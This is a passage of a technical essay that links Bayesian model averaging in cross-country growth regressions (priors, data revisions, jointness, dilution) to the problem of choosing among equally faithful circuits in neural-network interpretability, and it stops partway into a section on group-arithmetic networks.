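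A low inclusion probability is also weak evidence that a variable doesn't matter. In 1997 the Confucian share was the only variable to pass extreme bounds, and Sala-i-Martin remarked that it served as a marker for East Asia. The list of variables had no East Asian dummy then, but it had one in 2004, when the Confucian share ranked ninth. The method and the data had also changed, so the dummy may not explain the whole fall. But the two variables are close substitutes, like edges a and b in the three-edge example, so the inclusion probability of either one depends on whether the other is on the list.

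## How priors and data revisions changed the economists' answers

An inclusion probability depends on the prior as well as on the list of variables. Fernandez and colleagues and Sala-i-Martin and colleagues used quite different priors but got similar inclusion probabilities from the same data. Ley and Steel showed that this agreement was mostly accidental. Each method combines a prior on the number of variables with a prior on the size of their coefficients, and the differences between the two methods happened to cancel.

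### Two priors and what they cost

Suppose that each of $k$ variables enters the regression with the same probability $\theta$, whichever other variables are in it. A regression with $k_j$ variables then has the prior weight

$$P(M_j) = \theta^{k_j}(1-\theta)^{k-k_j}$$

If each of $k$ candidate variables has prior inclusion probability $\theta$, the expected number of variables in a model is $m = \theta k$. Adding one variable multiplies the model's prior weight by $\theta/(1-\theta)$, which equals $m/(k-m)$. Fernandez and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.5, so adding a variable left the weight unchanged. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues expected 7 variables out of 67, so each extra variable reduced the weight by a factor of 60/7, or about 8.6.

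A $\theta$ of 0.5 amounts to a firm belief that the right number of variables is close to 33, with a standard deviation of only about 4. It looks neutral because it gives every regression the same weight, but with 67 variables there are about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ regressions of 33 variables and only $8.7 \times 10^{8}$ of seven.

The second prior concerns the coefficients. Each regression needs one, because its marginal likelihood is an average over the values its coefficients might take. Most growth economists use the *g-prior*, which Arnold Zellner proposed in 1986:

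$$\beta_j \sim N\big(0,\; g\,\sigma^2 (Z_j'Z_j)^{-1}\big)$$

Here $Z_j$ holds the values of the variables in regression $j$ and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors. The matrix $\sigma^2(Z_j'Z_j)^{-1}$ is the ordinary sampling variance of the estimated coefficients. The prior is therefore centred on zero with a variance $g$ times as large as the sampling variance, and a large $g$ means that the analyst considers large coefficients plausible. (Ley and Steel define $g$ the other way up, as the inverse of this one.) With $n$ countries, the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of two regressions' marginal likelihoods, is

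$$\frac{p(y \mid M_i)}{p(y \mid M_j)} = (1+g)^{(k_j-k_i)/2}\left(\frac{1+g(1-R_i^2)}{1+g(1-R_j^2)}\right)^{-(n-1)/2}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in growth that a regression explains. The second factor rewards fit. The first penalizes size: if two regressions fit equally well and one has an extra variable, the larger one's weight is lower by a factor of $\sqrt{1+g}$.

A vaguer prior on the coefficients leads to a harsher penalty on added variables, because it spreads its weight over enormous coefficients that fit the data terribly, and these pull down the average fit. As Steel notes, a very large $g$ favours the regression with no variables at all, whatever the data. Making this prior as vague as possible is therefore not a safe choice.

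Two common choices for $g$ are $n$, which gives the prior about as much information as one observation, and $k^2$, which comes from a rule for limiting prediction risk. With 88 countries and 67 variables, the penalties are $\sqrt{88}$, or 9.4, and 67. The total penalty for an extra variable is each of these multiplied by the penalty from the first prior. The last column of the table shows the average number of variables that Ley and Steel found after seeing the data.

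| Prior on coefficients | Expected number of variables | Factor by which an extra variable divides the weight | Average number after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g = n$ | 33.5 | 9.4 | 14.2 |
| $g = k^2$ (Fernandez and colleagues) | 33.5 | 67 | 7.0 |
| $g = n$ (Sala-i-Martin and colleagues) | 7 | 80 | 6.2 |
| $g = k^2$ | 7 | 574 | 2.8 |

The two published methods agreed because they apply almost the same penalty for adding a variable, 67 and 80. If either group had changed just one of its two settings, its typical regression would have had about twice as many variables or fewer than half as many. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues' formula implicitly fixes $g$ at about $n$, although they had written that their approach "limits the effect of prior information". Ley and Steel argue that hiding a prior in this way only gives the analyst a false sense of security.

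### How far the inclusion probabilities move

Ley and Steel then computed inclusion probabilities for three growth data sets under eight combinations of priors. The next table shows the results under four of these combinations for the 41 variables of Fernandez and colleagues. The first two numeric columns use a fixed $\theta$ and $g = n$, and the last two use an uncertain $\theta$ and $g = k^2$.

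| Variable | Fixed $\theta$, 7 expected | Fixed $\theta$, 20.5 expected | Uncertain $\theta$, 7 expected | Uncertain $\theta$, 20.5 expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial income | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Equipment investment | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Years open to trade | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Hindu share of population | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Size of the labour force | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
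| Higher-education enrolment | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With a fixed $\theta$ and $g = n$, an economist who expects 7 variables would dismiss the Hindu share of the population, while one who expects about 20 would be nearly certain from the same data that it matters. But initial income, the Confucian share and equipment investment had inclusion probabilities above 0.75 under all eight combinations, and life expectancy and the sub-Saharan Africa dummy stayed above 0.50.

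Ley and Steel recommend treating $\theta$ as unknown and giving it a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and $(k-m)/m$. The analyst still chooses an expected number of variables, but the prior is less concentrated around it. With 67 variables and 7 expected, the standard deviation of the number of variables rises from 2.5 to 6.7, so the data can outweigh the analyst's guess. The last two columns of the table show that the guess then makes little difference.

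The evidence for their other recommendation, $g = k^2$, is weaker, because the choice of $g$ still makes a large difference. In the data set with 67 variables, an uncertain $\theta$ with a prior mean of 7 included variables gives a posterior mean of 5.3 if $g = n$ and 2.4 if $g = k^2$. Under the recommended combination, a single regression that contains only the East Asian dummy and the prevalence of malaria has over 60 per cent of the weight. Primary schooling can therefore have an inclusion probability of at most about 0.36, compared with 0.796 in the 2004 study.

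To compare how well the priors predict, Ley and Steel split each data set at random 100 times, fitted the regressions to 85 per cent of the countries and predicted growth in the rest. In the data with 41 variables, averaging gave the best predictions in 48 to 67 per cent of the splits, depending on the prior, and never gave the worst. The single best regression gave the worst predictions in 17 to 46 per cent. These results are good evidence for averaging. The tests did not settle the choice of $g$, but they did rule out combining $g = n$ with $\theta$ fixed at 0.5. In the data with 67 variables, averaging under that prior predicted worse than a regression with no variables in 51 of the 100 splits.

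### Why more data do not remove the sensitivity

As data accumulate, the prior matters less for the coefficients within one regression, but according to Steel, the weights given to the regressions remain sensitive to it.

A rough formula shows why. For a regression with one coefficient, the marginal likelihood is approximately

$$\text{best fit} \times \frac{\text{width of the range that the data allow}}{\text{width of the range that the prior allows}}$$

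The width of an economist's prior on a coefficient hardly affects the estimate of that coefficient within a regression, because it scales the support for every plausible value equally. The width does matter when the economist compares that regression with one that omits the variable, because it no longer cancels out. If one economist's prior is ten times as wide as another's, their odds on including the variable differ by a factor of ten, and adding more countries to the 88 in the data would not shrink that difference.

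More data can still make a factor of ten unimportant. If the variable matters, the evidence for it grows quickly with the sample, and both economists end up nearly certain that it does. Steel reports conditions under which the weight of the true regression approaches 1 as the sample grows, provided that it is among the candidates. The prior remains decisive when the leading candidates fit almost equally well, as they did in growth economics, where there are not many more countries to add to the sample.

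### The same countries, measured again

Revisions to the data were a harder test. Growth economists take most of their income figures from the Penn World Table, which converts national incomes into comparable units. Its compilers revise it periodically, and Sala-i-Martin and colleagues had used version 6.0. In *Determinants of Economic Growth*, Ciccone and Jarocinski (2009) repeated the analysis for the same period, 1960 to 1996, with versions 6.1 and 6.2. They kept the earlier standard for robustness, an inclusion probability above about 10 per cent.

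Of the 23 variables that were robust under at least one of the two newer versions, 13 were robust under only one. Most of the disagreements were large. Ten variables had an inclusion probability above 50 per cent in at least one of these versions, and for eight of them the probability changed by more than 40 percentage points between the two. The inclusion probability for the price of investment goods, one of the best-supported variables in 2004, was 77 per cent in version 6.0, 98 per cent in 6.1 and 2 per cent in 6.2. The probability for fertility rose from 3 per cent in version 6.0 to 91 per cent in 6.2. The prevalence of malaria was robust in version 6.0 but in neither of the later versions, and another economist had already used the original finding to estimate what malaria costs poor countries.

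The revisions were modest, with a correlation of 93.3 per cent between growth rates in versions 6.1 and 6.2. Ciccone and Jarocinski trace the instability to how steeply each regression's weight responds to its fit. With 88 countries, if a revision lowers the sum of squared errors by 1.5 per cent in every regression that includes a variable, that variable's inclusion probability almost doubles relative to the others.

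They illustrate this with single-variable regressions. In version 6.1, years of openness to trade explained 33 per cent of the variation in growth and received 84 per cent of the weight. The sixth-best variable explained 25 per cent but received 0.6 per cent of the weight. In version 6.2, the weight on openness fell to 3 per cent, and the weight on the East Asian dummy rose from 6 to 97 per cent.

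A variable's inclusion probability depends mainly on its few best regressions, so small errors in the data do not average out over the thousands that include it. Ciccone and Jarocinski checked this with three-variable regressions, with each variable appearing in 2,145 of them. When the squared errors of a variable's best regression fell by 1 per cent, its inclusion probability rose by at least 28 per cent.

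They also added random noise to the growth rates in version 6.1 to produce 30 artificial data sets, each at least 97.5 per cent correlated with the original. Nearly half of the 67 variables were robust in some of these data sets but not in others. The priors of Fernandez and colleagues and those that Ley and Steel recommend gave much the same results, so the problem does not depend on which of these priors is used.

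Ciccone and Jarocinski concluded that international income data are too inaccurate for an analysis that starts with no assumptions about which variables matter. They suggested using comparisons between countries only as extra evidence for hypotheses already supported by data on regions, industries, or individual firms and households.

### Robust ambiguity

Feldkircher and Zeugner (2012), in *The impact of data revisions on the robustness of growth determinants*, replied that much of the instability came from how Ciccone and Jarocinski had set up the comparison. The samples for the three versions of the data had 88, 84 and 79 countries, so some of the apparent effect of revising the figures came from dropping countries. When Feldkircher and Zeugner used the same countries throughout, the results became more stable.

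They also argued that a fixed, large $g$ tends to concentrate the weight on very few regressions, which Feldkircher and Zeugner (2009), in *Benchmark Priors Revisited*, had called the "supermodel effect". They proposed giving $g$ a distribution as well, called a *hyper-g prior*, so that the data help determine it. Noisy data lead to a smaller $g$, which lowers the penalty on extra variables and slightly reduces the reward for fit, so the weight spreads over more regressions.

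In the tutorial *Replicating The Impact of Data Revisions on the Robustness of Growth Determinants*, Feldkircher and Zeugner (2011) divided each variable's highest inclusion probability in the three versions by its lowest. The average ratio fell from 43 with the original samples and $g = k^2$ to 19 with the same countries in each version, and to 5 when they also used the hyper-g prior. These figures are rough because the demonstration used 5,000 draws, while the published study used 80 million.

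Rockey and Temple (2015) instead made the analysis less agnostic by always including initial income and dummies for the main regions of the world, and averaging only over the remaining variables. Bruns and Ioannidis say in *Determinants of economic growth* (2020) that this also greatly reduces how much the results vary between versions of the data.

Both remedies gave stable but much less informative answers. For growth from 1960 to 1996, the inclusion probabilities were fairly even, so it was hard to call some variables more important than others, a result known in the literature as "robust ambiguity". Stability isn't enough to recommend a method, since one that gave every variable a probability of 0.5 would be perfectly stable and useless. But the even spread is easier to believe here than the earlier lists, because those lists changed after data revisions that nobody had thought important.

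Bruns and Ioannidis then applied both remedies to a new data set with 37 variables and 63 countries, covering 1960 to 2010. They moved a 35-year window through the data and repeated the averaging at each position. They counted a variable as relevant if its inclusion probability exceeded its prior value of 0.218. From 1960 to 1995, only one variable, being landlocked, passed, and from 1965 to 2000 none did. From 1975 to 2010, nine variables passed, most of them related to population, education, investment or trade. Population had the highest probability, at 0.82. So the ambiguity may be specific to the early decades rather than common to growth regressions in general.

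Better measurement in later years could produce the same pattern. Bruns and Ioannidis doubt this is the main explanation, because some of the largest increases were for variables that were easy to measure all along, such as land area, but they can't rule it out for education and investment. The trend is also less steady in their shorter, 20-year windows, with three relevant variables in the first window, seven from 1980 to 2000 and five from 1990 to 2010.

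### Substitutes and near-duplicates

Some of the movement in these figures is less alarming because support shifted between related variables. Ciccone and Jarocinski also computed the probability that a regression includes at least one variable from a group. For the regional group, this probability was fairly consistent between versions 6.1 and 6.2, even though the African dummy gained support and the East Asian dummy lost it. The claim that region matters was therefore more stable than either claim about a particular region. The probabilities for most other groups were less consistent, and the one for population growth rose from 15 to 92 per cent.

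To find such pairs, economists need a measure of jointness. Gernot Doppelhofer and Melvyn Weeks proposed comparing how often two variables appear together with how often they would if they appeared independently:

$$\ln \frac{P(i \cap j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

A positive value indicates complements, and a negative value indicates substitutes. For edges a and b in the three-edge example, the measure is $\ln(0.20/0.33)$, or about −0.5, which confirms that they are substitutes. The value looks mild because Doppelhofer and Weeks called a pair significant complements only if the value exceeded 1.

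Ley and Steel (2006), in *Jointness in Bayesian Variable Selection With Applications to Growth Regression*, point out that this scale is hard to read. The measure can never reach 1 for any pair that includes a variable with an inclusion probability above 0.37. If two variables always appear together, the measure is about 0.1 when their shared inclusion probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1, although the dependence is perfect in both cases.

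Doppelhofer and Weeks later proposed a second measure. It multiplies the probabilities of "both" and "neither", divides by the product of the probabilities of "only the first" and "only the second", and takes the logarithm. Ley and Steel prefer two simpler ratios, which divide the probability of both variables by the probability of at least one, or by the probability of exactly one. The table applies all four measures to the three-edge example.

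| Measure | Edges a and b | Edges a and c |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio to independence | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Log of (both × neither) ÷ (only first × only second) | −2.64 | −∞ |
| Both ÷ at least one | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Both ÷ exactly one | 0.27 | 1.22 |

Every measure indicates that a and b are substitutes. The last is the easiest to interpret. It means that circuits with exactly one of the two edges have nearly four times the weight of circuits with both. Ley and Steel object that the second measure can depend entirely on candidates with almost no weight. The entry of minus infinity illustrates their objection, since it is infinite only because none of the five circuits omits both a and c.

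Their own measures also have a drawback. The figure of 1.22 makes a and c look related, but c is in almost every candidate and would appear alongside nearly anything. The log ratio of −0.04 describes the pair better, because a and c are close to independent. It seems sensible to report both the simple ratio and the comparison to independence.

Near-duplicate variables also distort the prior. Suppose a theory of growth has one measurable variable, with a prior inclusion probability of 7/67, or 0.10. If researchers collect five measures of the same thing and treat them as independent, the prior probability that at least one of them enters the regression rises to 0.42. The theory is then treated as about four times as plausible only because it has been measured in more ways. The data may then split their support among the five measures, so that each looks unimportant.

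Statisticians call this problem dilution, and *dilution priors* try to correct it. One approach gives equal prior weight to each theory, then divides that weight among the regressions that represent it. Another multiplies a regression's prior weight by the determinant of the correlation matrix of its variables. For two variables with correlation $r$, the determinant is $1 - r^2$, so a correlation of 0.95 leaves the regression with about a tenth of its weight. This penalizes regressions that include both variables, but each variable can still enter alone at full weight, so the two corrections work best together.

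Dilution priors require the analyst to decide which variables are versions of the same thing, and this decision affects the results. Steel reports that Moser and Hofmarcher found that a dilution prior and a uniform prior predicted about equally well but gave very different inclusion probabilities. The growth results also remained sensitive to data revisions under dilution priors. When Ciccone and Jarocinski used these priors, five groups of related variables had inclusion probabilities above 50 per cent under version 6.1 or 6.2, and for two of the five, the probabilities still differed by more than 40 percentage points between versions.

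### Is the truth sparse?

A prior that favours regressions with few variables makes sense if only a few variables matter. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions With Big Data*, tested this assumption on data from macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance. Their "spike-and-slab" prior lets the data favour either a sparse model, which sets most coefficients to exactly zero, or a dense one, which keeps many predictors and shrinks their coefficients towards zero.

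The weight usually spread over a wide set of models, many with a large number of predictors, rather than settling on one sparse model. Giannone and colleagues reported in an earlier draft that a clearer pattern of sparsity emerged only if they strongly favoured very small models from the start. Steel remarks that the prior they used to show this was very tight, with an expected model size of less than one variable. Still, the result is a warning to anyone who finds a small model using a method that rewards small models, a problem Giannone and colleagues called the "illusion of sparsity".

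Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, ran three experiments on the prior used in a prepublication version of the study. They found that the pattern of sparsity changed with the prior on the coefficients, and that the method indirectly performed its own selection and shrinkage. Their criticism weakens the claim that economic data are dense, but it does not show that the data are sparse. With data of this kind, the answer may depend partly on the prior.

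### A penalty per edge is a prior on circuit size

Circuit researchers make the same choice whenever they charge a price for each edge. Many search methods look for the circuit $C$ that minimizes

$$L(C) + \lambda\,|C|$$

where $L(C)$ measures how badly the circuit reproduces the full model, $|C|$ is its number of edges and $\lambda$ is the penalty per edge. This is equivalent to maximizing

$$e^{-L(C)} \times e^{-\lambda |C|}$$

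If $L(C)$ is the negative logarithm of a likelihood, the first factor is that likelihood and the second is a prior on the size of the circuit. Steel's survey lists a prior of exactly this form for regressions. It is also the fixed-$\theta$ prior in another notation, with

$$\theta = \frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda}}$$

In these terms, the prior of 7 variables out of 67 is a penalty of $\ln(60/7)$, or about 2.1 per variable.

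The translation is close for methods that use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, and looser for other faithfulness scores. Apart from a constant, this divergence is the average negative log probability that the circuit assigns to tokens drawn from the full model. ACDC's threshold $\tau$, the minimum an edge must contribute to stay in the circuit, plays a similar role to $\lambda$.

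Such a prior can be strong even without a penalty. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so omitting the penalty implies an expected circuit size of about 16,245 edges, with a standard deviation of about 90. Setting the expected size to 68 edges, the size of the circuit that ACDC found for the date task, requires a $\lambda$ of about 6.2 and gives a standard deviation of only about 8 edges. Few researchers would claim to know a circuit's size that precisely before looking. Ley and Steel's remedy applies directly here. Giving $\theta$ a distribution instead of a fixed value can keep the expected size at 68 edges while raising the standard deviation to about 68.

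When researchers average the loss over $N$ prompts instead of adding it up, the equivalent prior is $e^{-N\lambda|C|}$, because the total loss is $N$ times the average. Doubling the number of prompts while keeping $\lambda$ fixed therefore squares the prior odds against every edge. The preference for small circuits grows as fast as the evidence, so a circuit that is still small after adding prompts may be small because of the penalty.

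## Small networks in which every circuit can be listed

GPT-2 small has more than $10^{9780}$ subsets of edges, too many to list, so nobody can check how much a penalty on edges determines which circuit the search finds. For their 2025 study, Méloux and colleagues therefore trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example, the XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, has 18 connections, which have at most $2^{18}$, or 262,144, subsets.

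### Circuit first or algorithm first

An explanation in this study consists of the algorithm the network carries out and the place in the network where it does so. Researchers can look for either one first.

The strategy that Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what" starts with the circuit. They ran every circuit as a separate network, with all other neurons and connections deleted, and kept the 85 that computed XOR without error on the validation data. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. For example, if a neuron's activation is about 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are, it is an OR gate with a cut-off of 0.3 and an AND gate with a cut-off of 0.7. The search went layer by layer, tried every cut-off that separated the values, and dropped a reading if it left some later neuron with no consistent gate. The circuits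 had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

"What-then-where" starts with the algorithm. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. The analyst picks one algorithm and looks for neurons that hold the results of its steps. To test the chosen neurons, the analyst replaces their activations with those from another pair of inputs. The score, called *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of cases in which the network's output matches what the algorithm would output if its intermediate result were changed in the same way. Both algorithms achieved perfect scores, in a total of 159 different placements.

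Méloux and colleagues listed every circuit but not every explanation. They counted 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement, but tested only two in this example. They also ignored gates spread over several neurons when interpreting the circuits. Both omissions made their count of explanations too low.

### What changes the counts

Méloux and colleagues repeated the exercise with other logic gates and other sizes of network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements found by starting with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. A network with five neurons per layer has 40 connections, which form about 1.1 trillion subsets, so they tested only circuits that omit more than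 30 per cent of the components. The larger figures are therefore again too low. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement.

Adding noise to the training inputs mattered less. It reduced the number of perfect circuits but increased the total number of interpretations, and it had no significant effect on the algorithm-first counts. Requiring a network of fixed size to compute several gates at once was more effective at reducing the number of explanations per gate, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates.

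*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar networks, found that networks with wider hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits, and that networks trained on simpler tasks had more redundant ones. Methods that push a network towards sparse connections, such as a penalty on large weights, were only weakly related to uniqueness. Both studies suggest that spare capacity is a large part of why circuits are not unique. This result is hard to extrapolate to language models, which are far wider but are also trained to do far more.

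Méloux and colleagues also trained one larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which were tiny. Each of these circuits works when attached to the untouched earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

In language models, researchers can list every candidate circuit only after choosing a small group of components. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) selected 12 neurons for each question and measured all 4,096 subsets. Each question took two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Patching in signals from a question about the first step alone often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching all 12 neurons had this effect, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to produce it.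 The enumeration is exact, but it covers only the 12 neurons that the selection method ranked highest.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly scored all 16,384 subsets of 14 preselected attention heads in GPT-2 small. They also scored every set of hidden units, with no need for preselection, in 30 small recurrent networks that read a sequence of binary digits and track whether the number of 1s so far is odd. All 30 networks were 100 per cent accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer at least 90 per cent of the time contained two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 and four units in one. So even a complete list of one network's circuits may be of little use for understanding another network with the same behaviour.

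### When every survivor fits perfectly

With a complete list, the analyst can write down the whole posterior distribution. A circuit that always gives the right output assigns a probability of 1 to the outputs observed, and a circuit that makes an error assigns them 0. The marginal likelihood therefore deletes some candidates and treats the rest alike:

$$P(C \mid y) = \frac{P(C)}{\sum_{C'\ \text{perfect}} P(C')}$$

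Only the prior can rank the remaining circuits. Equal weights give each of the 85 XOR circuits a probability of about 0.012. But an analyst could just as well give equal weight to each of the 45,543 interpretations. Then, as in the economists' dilution problem, a circuit with 1,000 interpretations would get ten times the weight of one with 100.

An even smaller network makes the role of the prior easier to see. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy example with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six parts:

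- $v_1$ outputs $x_2$
- $v_2$ and $v_3$ both output $x_1$
- $v_4$ and $v_5$ both output $x_1$ XOR $x_2$
- $v_6$ always outputs 0

The network combines all six with XOR. Two identical signals cancel, so the result is simply $x_2$.

Sixteen of the 64 subsets of parts give the right output for every input. Eight of them contain $v_1$, with both or neither of $v_2$ and $v_3$, and both or neither of $v_4$ and $v_5$. The other eight omit $v_1$ and contain exactly one of $v_2$ and $v_3$, and exactly one of $v_4$ and $v_5$. $v_6$ is optional in both groups. The table compares equal weights with two priors that favour small circuits.

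| | Equal weights | Each extra part halves the weight | Each extra part divides the weight by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the circuit {$v_1$} | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Total weight of the four two-part circuits without $v_1$ | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Inclusion probability of $v_1$ | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Inclusion probability of each of $v_2$ to $v_5$ | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Inclusion probability of $v_6$ | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
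| Probability of containing $v_1$, or one part from each pair | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, every part has an inclusion probability of 0.50, the same as before the test, even though the test eliminated 48 of the 64 candidates. Jointness doesn't reveal the evidence either, because any two parts appear together in 4 of the 16 remaining circuits, as they would if they were independent. The evidence appears only in claims about three or more parts, such as the one in the last row, so an analyst who published only inclusion probabilities would report that the experiment had found nothing.

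In the middle column, {$v_1$} is the most probable single circuit, yet $v_1$ is more likely to be absent than present, because the two-part circuits without it together have about twice the weight of {$v_1$}. A stronger penalty reverses this, even though the network and the test results are the same. Dividing the weight by 10 is still mild compared with the prior that expects 68 edges in GPT-2 small, which divides it by nearly 480 for each edge. That penalty would give {$v_1$} a weight of 0.99.

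The choice of search method can hide the same decision. A method that deletes one part at a time, as ACDC does, removes $v_6$ from this network and then stops, because deleting any other single part changes the output. It returns {$v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$, $v_4$, $v_5$}. A method that searches for the smallest faithful circuit returns {$v_1$}. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but their Jaccard overlap is 0.2.

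The smaller circuit, {$v_1$}, leaves out only parts that cancel each other. But those parts are active, and damaging $v_2$ in the running network would change its output to $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, which {$v_1$} gives no reason to expect. The smaller circuit shows how little is enough to produce the behaviour, while the larger one shows which parts the behaviour currently depends on. An analyst who wants to know the latter should not use a prior that favours small circuits, however natural it looks.

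### Attempts to break the ties

Researchers often also require circuits to be minimal, but Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal". The weakest requires at least one part to be indispensable to the circuit, and all 16 circuits meet it. In eight of them, removing any single part breaks the circuit. Five contain no smaller faithful circuit. Only the strictest meaning, which requires that no smaller faithful circuit exist anywhere in the network, leaves a single circuit, {$v_1$}. Choosing {$v_1$} on this basis relies on a prior preference for small circuits rather than on evidence.

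Harder experiments don't separate the 16 circuits in this network either. If the analyst ablates any one of them, the remaining parts of the network cancel and the output is always 0, so all 16 pass that test too. Swapping signals between two different inputs also fails to separate them, for the same reason.

"Which Circuit is it?", a 2026 series of forum posts, tried three kinds of test in turn on a trained XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons. Several candidate circuits were perfectly accurate, and counting edges did not always distinguish them because some had the same number of edges in different arrangements.

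The series began by observing the candidate circuits' outputs. The accuracy test rounds the network's continuous output to 0 or 1, so two circuits can agree on every rounded answer even when their raw outputs differ. The posts therefore compared outputs under noise and on inputs far outside the training range, such as 10 in place of 1. Candidates 34 and 44 still behaved too similarly to choose between them. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, the two tests separated the leading candidates but favored different ones. Candidate 44 withstood noise better than candidate 47, while 47 did better on the distant inputs.

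*Poking and Editing the Circuits* tested the candidates with interventions. If a circuit is a good explanation, changing a neuron inside it should alter the circuit's output and the full network's output in the same way, and changing a neuron outside it should make little difference. With activations in the normal range, candidate 34 matched the full network slightly better than candidate 44 did. With extreme values, nearly every candidate passed the test inside the circuit, so that test was uninformative, and every candidate failed the test outside it. Candidate 34 had the best simple average across the four conditions, but this is weak evidence because the average weights the conditions equally and the gap was small. The failure outside the circuit seems more significant than the ranking, because it means even the best candidate left out neurons that could change the behaviour.

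The counterfactual tests in *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* separated the candidate circuits most clearly. The post treated each circuit as one component and patched it in both directions between a clean and a corrupted run. Several candidates scored perfectly on both restoring and disrupting the behaviour. The post then patched everything outside each circuit in the same way. If a circuit is good, patching the rest of the network should neither restore the behaviour nor disrupt it, and candidate 34 alone had the highest score on both counts.

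That settled which neurons to keep, at least for this network, but not which connections. Candidate 34 has several variants with the same neurons but different edges, and all of them received the same scores. Some of these variants are not contained in one another. The post suggests that tests on activations may have reached their limit and proposes studying the network's weights instead. But if the test swaps the signals of whole neurons, it can't distinguish circuits that differ only in their edges. Patching individual edges might still separate some of these variants.

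### Stricter criteria or no unique answer

Méloux and colleagues see two ways forward. Researchers can tighten the criteria until fewer explanations pass, or they can stop expecting a unique one.

They propose taking stricter criteria from *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. It requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and to give a causal reason for each component it leaves out, whereas current tests mostly examine the circuit itself. The forum experiments support this proposal, since the scores that singled out candidate 34 measured the network around it. Hadad and colleagues tighten the criteria differently, using software to prove that a circuit matches the full network over a continuous range of inputs or replacement signals. In their vision networks, tiny perturbations broke circuits that had passed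 the usual tests on sampled inputs. Requiring such a proof would therefore rule out some "perfect" circuits that are perfect only on the examples tried.

It would not remove them all, because the 16 circuits in the toy example agree on every possible input, so no proof about their outputs can distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity can rule out the rest, since one extra node seems a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They allow that interpretability may have limits like those in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics start from different quantities and predict the same motions.

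The case for no longer requiring a unique explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute over a method for locating variables inside models. Makelov and colleagues objected that the method's interventions can activate dormant pathways and so give a wrong account of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the model. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that two incompatible accounts are harder to accept for someone who wants to understand the network.

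Even for prediction, tied explanations are interchangeable only on inputs where they have been shown to agree. The forum network trained almost without noise had candidates that matched on the four standard inputs but diverged on others. A user who picked one at random would be relying on luck for untested inputs. It is safer to keep all the tied candidates and check where their predictions differ, which takes little work in networks this small.

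A middle course may be to require uniqueness only up to some standard of equivalence. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* studies how to determine whether two models share an interpretation without first writing that interpretation down. The same idea could apply to circuits within one network. In the toy example, $v_2$ and $v_3$ compute the same thing, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$. If the analyst merges these duplicates and ignores parts that cancel or output nothing, the 16 circuits reduce to two mechanisms: reading $x_2$ directly, or recovering it from $x_1$ and $x_1$ XOR $x_2$. The standard of equivalence also affects the prior. The direct route has a probability of 0.2 if the analyst gives equal weight to the five circuits that contain no smaller faithful one, and 0.5 if the analyst gives equal weight to the two mechanisms.

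## Group arithmetic and the explanation nobody had listed

Even a complete list of circuits can leave out explanations, because someone has to think of an algorithm before anyone can test whether a network uses it. Between 2023 and 2024, three teams each proposed an explanation for networks trained on group arithmetic. They studied almost the same small networks, and the two later teams both concluded that earlier work had missed something.

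A *group* is, roughly, a set with a rule for combining any two members into another member. One member changes nothing, and every member has one that undoes it. The rearrangements of four items form a group. Swapping the first and third items turns 1234 into 3214, and reversing the order then gives 4123, so the two steps combine into a single rearrangement that moves the last item to the front. Reversing first and then swapping gives 2341, so the order of the steps matters.

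Five items can be rearranged in 120 ways, called permutations. The network receives two permutations, $x$ and $y$, and must identify their combination $xy$. Each neuron in its single hidden layer adds a number that depends on $x$ to a number that depends on $y$, then outputs the sum if positive and zero otherwise, an operation called ReLU. A final layer converts these outputs into a score for each possible answer $z$. There are only 14,400 possible input pairs, so researchers can test the network on all of them.

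### Matrices or cosets

Representation theory is the branch of mathematics that turns the members of a group into matrices, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two members. For hours on a clock, the matrices are rotations. Moving on by $k$ hours is a rotation by $\theta = 30k$ degrees:

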